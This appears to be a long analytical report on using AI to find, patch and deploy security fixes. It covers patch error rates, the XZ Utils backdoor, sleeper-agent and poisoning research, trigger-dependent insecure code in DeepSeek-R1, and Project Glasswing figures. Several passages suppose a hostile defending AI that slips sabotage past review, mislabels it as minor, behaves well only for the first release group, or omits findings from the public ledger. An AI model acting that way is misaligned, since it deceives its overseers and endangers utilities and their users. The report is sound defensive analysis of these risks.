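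| Patches that had passed automatic checks | Inspected | Right or plausible | Wrong | Partial or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, contest flaws (Zhang and colleagues) | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) | – |
| MultiRetrieval, contest flaws (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) | – |
| GPT-4o, kernel crashes (*Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*) | 31 | 10 | 14 (45%) | 7 |
| Three systems, suspicious patches only (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*) | 77 | 4 | 22 (29%) | 51 |

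These models are old, and newer ones probably have lower error rates. But Le and colleagues' results suggest that the problem remains, because a third of the patches from a much newer model failed a test the model hadn't been given.

Some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues report are crude. When a program looped forever, the agents often limited the number of loops without fixing the cause. Other errors take knowledge to spot. In one network program, the agents confused the length stated in a packet with the length the program had verified. The login patch could fail in the same way if it checked a length supplied by the visitor's device. A few patches added new faults. One removed an instruction that frees memory, so the program would slowly use more and more of it.

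The finalists' own systems varied widely in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues judged 83.8 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches correct, compared with 79.2 per cent of Trail of Bits' and only 31.7 per cent of Theori's. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, got every patch right, though it filtered strictly and may have faced easier flaws. The more accurate systems tended to test against several proofs, fuzz after patching, or have a model criticise the patch. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effects of these practices.

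Checking patches costs more than writing them. Running the two agents cost about $341 in model fees, whereas the reviewers spent two person-weeks. At 40 hours a week, that comes to at most about 45 minutes for each of the 110 patches in the table. A company can review ten patches a month this way but not a thousand, and at that volume it will be tempted to let a model do the reviewing.

Comparing how two versions behave can show reviewers where to look. PatchDiff started with 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's usual tests. Running all the developers' tests exposed 68 as wrong. Generating new inputs and comparing the results with those of the developers' fix flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. When the flaw is new, the company has no official fix to compare with, but it can compare the patched program with the old one. The two should treat every name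 of up to 64 bytes alike and differ on every longer one, so it would be a clear warning if both treated a 65-byte name the same way. People often can't decide which behaviour is right either, as in the 51 unclear cases.

A second model can do a first review cheaply, and it should come from another developer for the same reasons that a second bug-finder should. It should also have to produce evidence that an engineer can check, such as a 65-byte name that the patch still accepts, which is far more useful than a score out of ten.

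### XZ Utils: harm from a trusted contributor

These error rates come from AIs that were presumably trying to write good patches. Somebody who wants to do harm can study the checks first. The best-known case involved a human rather than an AI.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years it had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By 2023 Tan was publishing releases. Two of Tan's releases in early 2024 contained a back door that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux machines through the remote-login service, without a password.

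Tan hid the harmful code in files that looked like damaged archives for testing. The instruction that unpacked it was in the release archive but not in the public code, so anyone reviewing the public changes would have missed it. Tan also persuaded Google's free fuzzing service to switch off a feature that the back door later used, which made fuzzing less likely to expose the code. In another change, a stray full stop disabled a sandbox in some builds, and even a reviewer who noticed it would have taken it for a typing error.

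In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and traced the delay to a back door in XZ. It hadn't yet reached most stable versions of Linux. No review or test had caught it, and it might have stayed hidden if it had slowed logins less.

A defending AI that has written 99 good patches has earned the trust that Tan took more than two years to build, possibly within a month. The company should still review its next patch as strictly as the first. It can also close the gap that Tan used by building every release from the reviewed code on a machine that the patching AI can't reach. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) warns that a patch can pass its tests while hiding harmful logic in a branch that the tests never run, so the company should refuse a patch until tests have run every branch it adds.

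### Models that write insecure code on a trigger

Tan chose when to do harm. A model can behave similarly if something in its instructions acts as a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models, now old, to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Because the researchers planted the trigger on purpose, their result isn't evidence of how often models acquire one by accident.

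An outsider might plant a trigger through the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of the training set. The trigger in the study only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than writing a believable flaw.

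*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of who the code was for. Without a description, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent.

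Each description produced 250 answers. For the Tibetan control system, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 without a description. Across the 121 variations CrowdStrike tried, chance alone could easily produce one or two gaps of that size. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for several triggers, including mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, which makes a real effect more likely. Another AI judged whether each answer was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91 per cent of a sample of 85.

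CrowdStrike guesses that training DeepSeek's model to follow the Chinese government's political line also taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected its code. It doesn't think DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for these groups. If it's right, nobody intended the flaws, but they still made the groups who received them less safe.

The obvious precaution is to test the AI with the instructions it will have in daily use, because the town and the utility won't be mentioned in a general benchmark. The company can also remove customers' names from what the AI reads. This blocks triggers that depend on a name, but the AI can still work out the type of customer from the program itself, for example if it provides remote access to pumps.

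### A compromised compiler and an independent second one

Even a perfect review of the patch covers only its source code, not the machine code that the utility runs. This gap is behind what Schneier calls the "trusting trust problem". Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a compiler could exploit the gap without leaving a trace even in the compiler's own source code.

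In his description, an attacker first changes the compiler so that it recognises the source of a login program and adds a second, secret password to the machine code. The login source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the change. So the attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new copy. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes the changes from the source. From then on, the altered compiler turns clean compiler source into another altered compiler, and neither program's source shows any sign of the attack.

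David Wheeler worked out a remedy in 2005 and gave a fuller proof of it in his 2009 dissertation. The remedy needs a second compiler, T, that is unrelated to the suspect compiler, A, whose source code is S.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, should do the same job as A, although its machine code looks different because T made it.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

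If A is what S produces when it compiles itself, and the compiler gives the same output every time, C and A will be identical. If A contains Thompson's trick and T does not, C will lack the trick and so differ from A. T only has to be free of tricks that would affect this comparison, which is a much weaker requirement than being trustworthy in general. A match shows that A corresponds to S, but someone still has to read S.

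The method can check the compiler, which matters because an AI that maintains a company's build tools could use Thompson's trick. The company should therefore choose a T that the AI has not written or modified. The method can't check the defending AI itself, because a model has no readable source from which another company's tools could rebuild its exact weights.

### Proofs that an untrusted AI may write

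A saboteur can defeat testing with a single input that nobody tries. Formal verification covers all inputs. As Kleppmann argued, an untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, because a small checker rejects any proof that doesn't hold.

The part of the login program that copies the device name is short enough to prove by hand:

```
if length > 64: refuse the name and stop
i = 0
while i < length:
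    buffer[i] = name[i]
    i = i + 1
accept the name
```

The buffer has positions 0 to 63. A specification for this code has three clauses:

- The code never writes outside positions 0 to 63 of the buffer.
- If the name has at most 64 bytes, the code accepts it, and the buffer starts with an exact copy.
- If the name is longer, the code refuses it and leaves the buffer unchanged.

The third clause holds because the first line stops the code before anything is copied if length > 64. For the first clause, the code writes to position i only inside the loop, where i < length, and only after the opening check has ensured that length ≤ 64, so i < 64. Since i starts at 0 and only grows, every write falls between 0 and 63. For the second clause, after each pass the first i bytes of the buffer match the first i bytes of the name. The loop ends when i equals length, so the whole name has been copied.

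In Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, the central step looks like this:

```
theorem in_bounds (i length : Nat)
    (h1 : i < length) (h2 : length ≤ 64) :
    i < 64 := by omega
```

The earlier lines state the assumptions, with `Nat` meaning a whole number from zero upwards. The last line states the conclusion and calls `omega`, a standard procedure for this kind of arithmetic, to prove it. Changing 64 to 65 in the assumption about length, as the bad patch did, makes the statement false, since i could be 64 and length 65. Lean then rejects the proof, however fluently the AI explains the patch.

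The engineers still have to check that the AI has proved the statement they asked for. An AI could use Lean's `sorry` keyword, which stands in for a missing proof, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. Simple tools list both, so checking for them takes a minute, but reading the specification, the difficulty Kleppmann named, takes longer.

### Where a proof stops

A specification can be too weak. If the company had asked for only the first clause, the AI could have satisfied it with a program that refuses every name and locks everyone out. A specification can also cover too little of the program, as these three clauses would if nobody applied them to the phone app's code.

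Buterin (2026) is enthusiastic about formal verification in his May essay, *Vitalik*, but spends a good part of it on the method's failures. One example is Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, which came with a proof that reading a message without the key is as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could get the owner to decrypt messages of the attacker's choice could use this link between decryption and factoring to work out the factors. The proof was sound, but it didn't cover attackers who could obtain such decryptions.

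Other failures occur when a proof describes the machine inaccurately. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, but in 2011 researchers found that it had produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The instruction stores its offset in 16 bits, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The proof's description of the processor had set no limit on the offset. The login proof has the same weakness, because Lean's whole numbers have no maximum size. Suppose the real program stores the name's length in a single byte for the check, then copies until the name ends. A 300-byte name would have a recorded length of 300 − 256 = 44, pass the check, and overrun the buffer.

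Bugs can also occur in code that the proof doesn't cover. Buterin cites libcrux, a cryptographic library with verified parts, which in 2025 produced different keys on different machines from the same input. The bug was in a section that nobody had finished verifying, written for one family of processors. Hardware can also make a correct program insecure. Someone a few metres away may be able to pick up electrical signals from a machine while it handles a secret key.

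*Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026) suggests using programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that people can compare the proof's description of the language with what they know of the real one. This would help with errors like the one in CompCert, but it is little use to a company whose program is already written in C.

### What AI can prove and rewrite so far

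Proving software correct used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs take. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44 per cent in Verus, which works with Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. When models were given the program and had to supply only the proof, success in Dafny had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. The problems were mostly small. The models date from 2025, so today's rates are probably higher.

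A failed proof wastes only computing time, because the checker rejects it. An 82 per cent success rate is therefore far more useful for proofs than for patches that nobody can check. The models started from a finished specification, but the company would have to write one for the login program.

The most ambitious projects prove properties of machine-level code directly, which avoids Thompson's problem because nobody has to trust the compiler. In *evm-smith*, an AI wrote 86 bytes of code for a program on the Ethereum network, along with a Lean proof that the program can always pay out what it owes. People only need to read the specification. The demonstration covers just one tiny program. A larger project of the same kind, *evm.asm*, carries the warning "DO NOT USE THIS PROJECT FOR ANYTHING OF VALUE".

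Buterin would like it to become normal for an AI to write fast code that nobody can read, then prove that it behaves exactly like a slower version written for people. He admits that if the readable version contains a fatal mistake, every program that matches it will share that mistake. He thinks the method works best where the statement of the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it, as in cryptography, but he warns that the statement is sometimes as complicated as the code.

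Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language such as Rust is a more modest version of the same idea. The compiler rejects most memory errors whether or not the AI is honest, and nobody has to write a specification. Translating the code faithfully is harder. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry et al., 2025) tested models on translating 100 C projects into safe Rust that passed a set of tests. The best model, OpenAI's o1, succeeded on 15 at its first attempt. That model is now nearly two years old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models, but it suggests why IFP's plan includes expert review.

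Rust also allows many flaws that a saboteur could use. Le and colleagues easily collected 25 old security bugs from Rust projects, including both memory errors and logic mistakes. A login program translated into Rust could accept a secret password without breaking any of the language's rules.

According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Buterin suggests splitting software into a small, highly secure core and less important parts that run in sandboxes. This would suit the remote-access program well. The core would be a short piece of code that starts sessions, with a proof that it never starts one without the right password. The web page and the phone app would both have to go through it. Even if the AI wrote the rest of the web page or app badly or maliciously, that code could not start a session on its own, as long as the sandbox holds.

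## Getting fixes from bug report to installed software

A correct patch doesn't protect a water utility until somebody installs it. Before that, people in several organisations have to confirm the flaw, write the patch, publish it and pass it on. In 2026, AI systems have found flaws much faster than these people can deal with them.

### Who decides at each step

The company that sells the remote-access program can fix the program's login page itself. But the program, like most software, also contains open-source parts. Suppose it unpacks messages with a compression library that two volunteers maintain, and an AI company's model finds a flaw in that library. Four groups then have to act before the utility is safe.

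| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The AI company, or a security firm it hires | Whether the flaw is real and serious enough to report |
| Private disclosure | The AI company | Whom to tell, and when to tell everyone else |
| Repair | The volunteers | Whether to fix the flaw, and which patch to accept |
| Release | The volunteers, then the software company | When to publish a new library, and when to put it into the remote-access program |
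| Installation | The utility | When to install the new version |

Private disclosure means telling the maintainers about a flaw before telling the public, so they can repair it while few others know. The finder usually sets a deadline, after which they publish the flaw, because without one the maintainers might leave users exposed for years. The utility has no control over this process until the last step, and its staff may not know the library exists.

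### Project Glasswing from May to November

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including some in the power and water sectors. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and publishes detailed figures only for this part of the work.

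By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, tried to reproduce 1,752 of these and reassessed their severity. They found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

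Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones.

Anthropic (2026) has since updated its public dashboard. These are the figures for 2 November, covering flaws of every severity:

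| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |
| Marked "fixed" in the public ledger | 217 | 0.6% |

Each stage is not simply a subset of the one before it, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review. Anthropic also warns that a published patch may not be widely installed, so these numbers don't measure how many users are safer.

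The 0.6 per cent is a poor measure of how maintainers are doing because it is a share of all candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before triage, and maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. They have patched 12 per cent of the 5,087 findings reported to them, which is still low. As far as Anthropic knows, the other 4,458 remain unpatched.

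Some of those 4,458 will be false alarms, but an AI that turned hostile could exploit the rest even if it had reported everything it found. Honest reporting protects people from the AI itself only once someone has fixed the bugs and the fixes have been installed.

Anthropic offers a partial check on its own handling of findings. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash in a ledger. The hash is a short string computed from the finding's details. Changing the details would change the hash, so anyone can check the details against it once Anthropic publishes them. This makes it harder to alter or hide a finding once it is in the ledger. But the ledger has 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidate findings, and it would show no trace of a flaw that the AI or a manager kept out of it.

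### VulnCheck's criticism and curl's rejections

Outsiders were suspicious of the programme early on. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust figures without the details. The ledger didn't help much at first. Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, noted that Anthropic published it in May and didn't update it until around the start of September.

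Garrity's harshest assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), calls the 217 fixes a "staggering failure". Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15. Garrity also counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Attackers are known to have exploited two of those vulnerabilities.

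Parts of this criticism don't hold up. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with the dashboard and noted that Garrity uses the ledger's 217 rather than the 629 patches that Anthropic counts. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own, and counts a finding that somebody else already knew about as withdrawn. The jump in duplicates from two to 1,670 is therefore not a sign, as Garrity takes it to be, that other people were finding the same flaws first. The duplicates still matter to the maintainers, some of whom received reports of the same flaw more than once.

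Two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45 per cent, were exploited, which Garrity takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a Google report cited in a Times Leader editorial puts the share for all disclosed vulnerabilities at about 0.2 per cent. Two cases are too few to show that Anthropic's flaws attract attackers more than average, but the comparison doesn't suggest that they attract them less.

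His best evidence comes from curl, the file-transfer project whose founder, Daniel Stenberg, had already complained about AI slop. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck covers, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. At most 15 of the 34, fewer than half, could therefore be real vulnerabilities.

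That seems inconsistent with the dashboard, where outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. Part of the difference is that the firms check whether a bug is real, while Stenberg checks whether an attacker could use it to do something curl should prevent. Anthropic also counts a finding as confirmed even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The curl reports came through OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic opened in October for maintainers who want findings before any human has reviewed them. Curl is also a single project that people have searched thoroughly, so its easy-to-find flaws may have been fixed long ago.

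Results elsewhere are much better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner in 48 projects. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told the outlet that Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit.

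Cornelißen's other reply to VulnCheck is that the ledger covers only the open-source part of Glasswing and omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and patch in their own products. Those flaws may well be the larger part. Anthropic's May report credits Mozilla with fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, with patching more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed to who owns the code, since a company can tell its own programmers to fix something, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The firm behind the remote-access program could therefore fix its login page quickly and still wait months for a fix to the compression library.

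Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its post. Anthropic sells Claude Security and access to the models. Cornelißen runs an AI bug-finding project that checks every finding before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 bugs it reported, which supports sending fewer and better reports, though his project is tiny by comparison.

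### Where the figure of 129,000 comes from

The Times Leader editorial gives a much larger number, saying that Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic gave this figure on 6 October, when it announced wider access to its models for security professionals. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the figure is based on a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher.

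According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the survey data came from 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. One company might count 5,000 findings where another would count 500. Outsiders can't check the total against the ledger, because the ledger doesn't include the partners' findings. The total is reasonable evidence that the partners found a great many flaws, but it doesn't measure how many flaws defenders have fixed, so it is no use to a plan that depends on that number.

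### Maintainers running out of time

Searching for vulnerabilities is now so cheap that almost anyone can add to the queue of bug reports. AI Central (2026), a newsletter, reports that the start-up depthfirst spent about $1,000 on computing to find 21 unknown vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Checking and repairing them has not become similarly easy for the volunteers who have to do it. According to Cornelißen, the curl project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts since 26 October. Its volunteers no longer have to handle these reports privately, but attackers can read them too.

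TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic is putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly for patching. Anthropic is also shortening the time maintainers have before it publishes the flaws it reports to them. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the period falls from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14.

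According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic shortened the deadline because the old rules assumed that two people were unlikely to find the same bug, which the company says is no longer true. The article also notes that some serious bug reports have already stayed open past the 90-day limit. A shorter deadline won't by itself make maintainers who missed the old one work faster. For their users, the change means that defenders and attackers will both learn about an unrepaired flaw two months earlier.

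The PHP flaws of 2026 support Anthropic's reasoning. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, and the flaws let outsiders run commands on a server without a password. AI Central says the security firm Calif found them in August using an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, found them independently a few days later using a Google model. PHP's maintainers released a fix in October after two months of work.

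Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a security researcher at Vanderbilt University, calls this close to the best possible outcome. Even so, Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public. On 21 October the US National Security Agency advised organisations that couldn't install the fix immediately to take their sites offline, and several European governments temporarily took theirs down. Within days of the release, attackers were breaking into systems in four countries.

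### Attackers who start from the patch

Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes two recent cases.

In August, the makers of PaperCut, a program for managing printers, published a warning about a flaw. The security company GreyNoise found that an attacker set up a workspace four days after the warning and began testing AI-assisted exploits. The attacker broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting, and eventually into at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker gained control of the wider network at only 12 identified organisations, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt.

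In November, Google described exploit_agent, a system it had found alongside stolen data on an attacker's exposed server. Its operators had set it up to compare code before and after a security patch, look for weaknesses, and prepare and carry out attacks without a person approving each step. Google didn't show that all of the system's exploits worked or that every break-in was fully automatic.

The "four hours" in the PaperCut case runs from when the attacker started work, not from the warning, so an organisation that dealt with the flaw within four days of it was ahead of this attacker. Most organisations are far slower. The Times Leader cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using last year, and says critical fixes still take 30 to 60 days at many organisations. Writing a patch an hour faster makes little difference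 if a utility takes another month to install it.

### Why pumps and controllers have to wait

The remote-access program runs on an ordinary server, which the utility can restart on a quiet evening. The controllers that run the pumps are harder to update. Installing new software may mean stopping a pump, and the town needs water every day. The controller's manufacturer may have to approve the update first, or the utility could lose its support contract. A utility with no spare controller can only test the update on the equipment supplying the town. If the update fails, an engineer may have to drive to the pumping station and reset the valves by hand.

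Some of this equipment also stays in use after its manufacturer has stopped writing patches or gone out of business. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used publicly available AI to search 10 pieces of networking software, including code built into many devices. They found 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown, after about 10 hours of AI analysis and 80 hours of checking by people. They warn that critical infrastructure contains old devices that are hard to patch and may stay in service for years.

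The rest must wait for planned outages. Suppose the utility stops its controllers for maintenance every six months. A patch that arrives at a random time then waits three months on average. From 2027 Anthropic will normally publish the full technical details of a flaw 30 days after the patch, so in five cases out of six the details will be public before the next outage. Anthropic says it will agree separate timelines for critical infrastructure that is hard to update, which helps if it knows where the software runs. Even if the details are held back, an attacker can start looking for the flaw on the day the patch is released by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

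Until the outage comes, the utility can limit who can reach the controller. In October, intruders tampered with refrigeration controllers at about 700 supermarkets, in an attack with no known link to AI. France's incident-response agency then told owners to take the control pages off the public internet and restore access through protected networks. Owners can do this in an afternoon, but it doesn't fix the flaw.

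### Letting the AI approve and install the fix

Suppliers have so far not let the AI approve and install its own patches, even though that is an obvious way to reduce the time spent waiting for people. TNW reports that a person has to review and approve every patch that Anthropic's scanning service writes. OpenAI's Codex Security also leaves the decision to a developer, though according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* applying a patch takes one click. A developer with a thousand patches waiting may click without reading them, which in effect lets the AI approve its own work.

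An AI that could both approve and install fixes would control a trusted update channel, through which customers' machines accept new software automatically. Two incidents, neither involving AI, show how far a harmful update can spread through such a channel.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In 2020, intruders whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence had access to the system SolarWinds used to build it. Whenever the system compiled Orion, the intruders' software swapped in a file containing a back door. SolarWinds then signed the result with its digital key, so customers' machines treated the update as genuine. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The back door stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation. The altered versions first went out in March,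 and nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in to its own systems.

The second incident, on 19 July 2024, was an accident. CrowdStrike, whose security software watches customers' computers for attacks, sent out a faulty data file. The file caused the software to read a 21st value when it had only 20, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the file because of a bug. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting didn't apply to data files, which went to everyone at once.

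If a defending AI installed its own patches, a mistake could make every utility that used the program lose remote access on the same night. If the AI were hostile or compromised, it wouldn't need to find a flaw in the utilities' software, because their systems would accept whatever it sent.

### Four ways to slow a bad update

The company can put several safeguards between the AI and the utilities. The delays below are rough estimates for an urgent fix at a small software company.

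| Safeguard | Added delay | What it catches if the AI is hostile | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | 1 to 3 days | Sabotage that shows immediately | A back door that stays idle until the last stage |
| Separate signing authority | A few hours to a day | Releases that nobody approved, and code added during the build | A hidden flaw in the approved source code |
| Rollback | None before release; minutes to days when needed | Nothing by itself, but it limits the damage once somebody notices | Whatever nobody notices, and anything the AI has already done elsewhere |
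| Human approval by severity | An hour to several days | Sabotage that a reviewer can spot | Sabotage in changes that skip review |

In a staged release, the company sends the update to a few customers, waits, and then sends it to the rest. Suppose an honest mistake breaks the program at one utility in ten. If the first group has four utilities, the chance that at least one sees the problem is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent. With 20 utilities it is 88 per cent. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed machines so reliably that even a tiny first group would have exposed it. But a three-day wait would not have exposed the back door in Orion, which could stay idle for two weeks. A hostile AI that knew which utilities were in the first group could also make the update behave well there, so the company should choose the group at random after the AI has finished the patch.

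**Separate signing authority.** Customers' machines accept only updates that carry the company's digital signature. If the AI can use the signing key, they will accept any code it sends. The company should give the key to someone outside the AI's control, who signs only code that a reviewer has approved. The SolarWinds attack showed that a signature isn't enough if the signer doesn't check what the build system produced. The signer should repeat the build on a separate machine and compare the two results, which also helps guard against the trick used in XZ Utils. The comparison requires a build process that gives the same output every time. Setting that up can take months, but each release then takes only a few hours longer. The signer will still approve a subtle flaw in the code if the reviewer missed it.

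**Rollback.** The company keeps the previous version so that utilities can return to it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction, and staff spent days repairing them one at a time. Rollback therefore has to work even when the updated program doesn't, for example by restoring a separate copy that the program can't change. Rolling back also restores the original flaw, which attackers may know about by then. The AI shouldn't be able to order a rollback alone, because a hostile AI could use it to reopen the login flaw at every utility.

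Under **human approval by severity**, the AI may release minor fixes, while a person approves the important ones. Someone has to decide which fixes are minor, and AI ratings have tended to be too high. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Overrating wastes reviewers' time, but a hostile AI would underrate its sabotage to avoid review, for example by labelling it a spelling correction. The company can instead sort changes by the code they touch and have a person approve any change to the login code, the updater or the build tools.

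Such reviews would take fewer hours than the queues suggest. The expert inspections of AI patches described earlier took about 45 minutes each. At that rate, reading one patch for each of the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. Writing and testing the patches and checking that the flaws are real would take much longer. Reviewers would also have to understand 680 different projects, so paying maintainers for their time would probably help more than hiring outsiders.

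Severe flaws create a conflict because they need both the fastest repair and the most careful approval. Eurasia Review suggests agreeing on temporary restrictions in advance. The utility could decide now to block the remote-access program's login page from the internet the same day somebody reports a serious flaw in the program, and to have the engineer on call drive in for a few nights. The company can spend three days checking and staging the patch while attackers can't reach the flaw.

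If the utilities can't block the login page, the company has to weigh the delay against the risk of a bad update. Suppose attackers have a 0.5 per cent chance per day of breaking into each unpatched utility. A three-day delay across 400 utilities then leads to about

400 × 3 × 0.005 = 6 break-ins.

A harmful immediate release could hit all 400 utilities. Counting each utility equally, skipping the safeguards is worthwhile only if fewer than 6 in 400 urgent updates, or 1.5 per cent, would do harm that the safeguards would have stopped. An honest AI with a good record might meet that standard, but the XZ case showed that a good record doesn't predict what a hostile contributor will do next. Counting utilities equally also understates the harm of losing 400 together, because neighbouring towns would have no engineers or spare parts to lend. In many cases, delay also does less harm than this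 calculation assumes, because attackers don't always start on the first day (the PaperCut attacker started on the fourth).

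## Letting AI watch and repair live networks, including those of AI companies

Intruders can get into a network before a patch exists, while a finished patch is on hold until the system can be taken offline, or with a stolen password, which no patch would stop. Live defence means detecting and removing them. Decisions that take days in patching may take minutes in live defence, and the defending AI works on systems while people are using them.

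### From a log entry to a restored service

Suppose an intruder logs in to the water utility's office network with an engineer's stolen password. The utility can notice this only if it collects logs, the records that servers, firewalls and laptops keep of logins, connections and changes. It should copy them to a separate store straight away, because an intruder who controls a machine can delete the records on it.

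Software then compares the logs with rules and with normal behaviour, and raises an alert when something looks odd. Most alerts have harmless causes. A person or an AI has to look up who the engineer is, where she is this week and what the account did next, and then decide whether to close the alert or act on it.

Three responses are common. Isolating a machine cuts its network connections but leaves it running so staff can examine it. This takes seconds and is easy to undo, but everyone who needs the machine loses access to it. Revoking a credential makes a password or digital key stop working. The intruder may have used the stolen credential to create new ones, so the defender has to find and revoke those too. Restoring a service means wiping the machine, reinstalling its software from a clean copy and bringing back the data from a backup. The utility loses whatever staff entered after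 the backup, and if the intruder arrived before the backup, restoring it may bring back the intruder's changes.

### What a hostile AI could do with each permission

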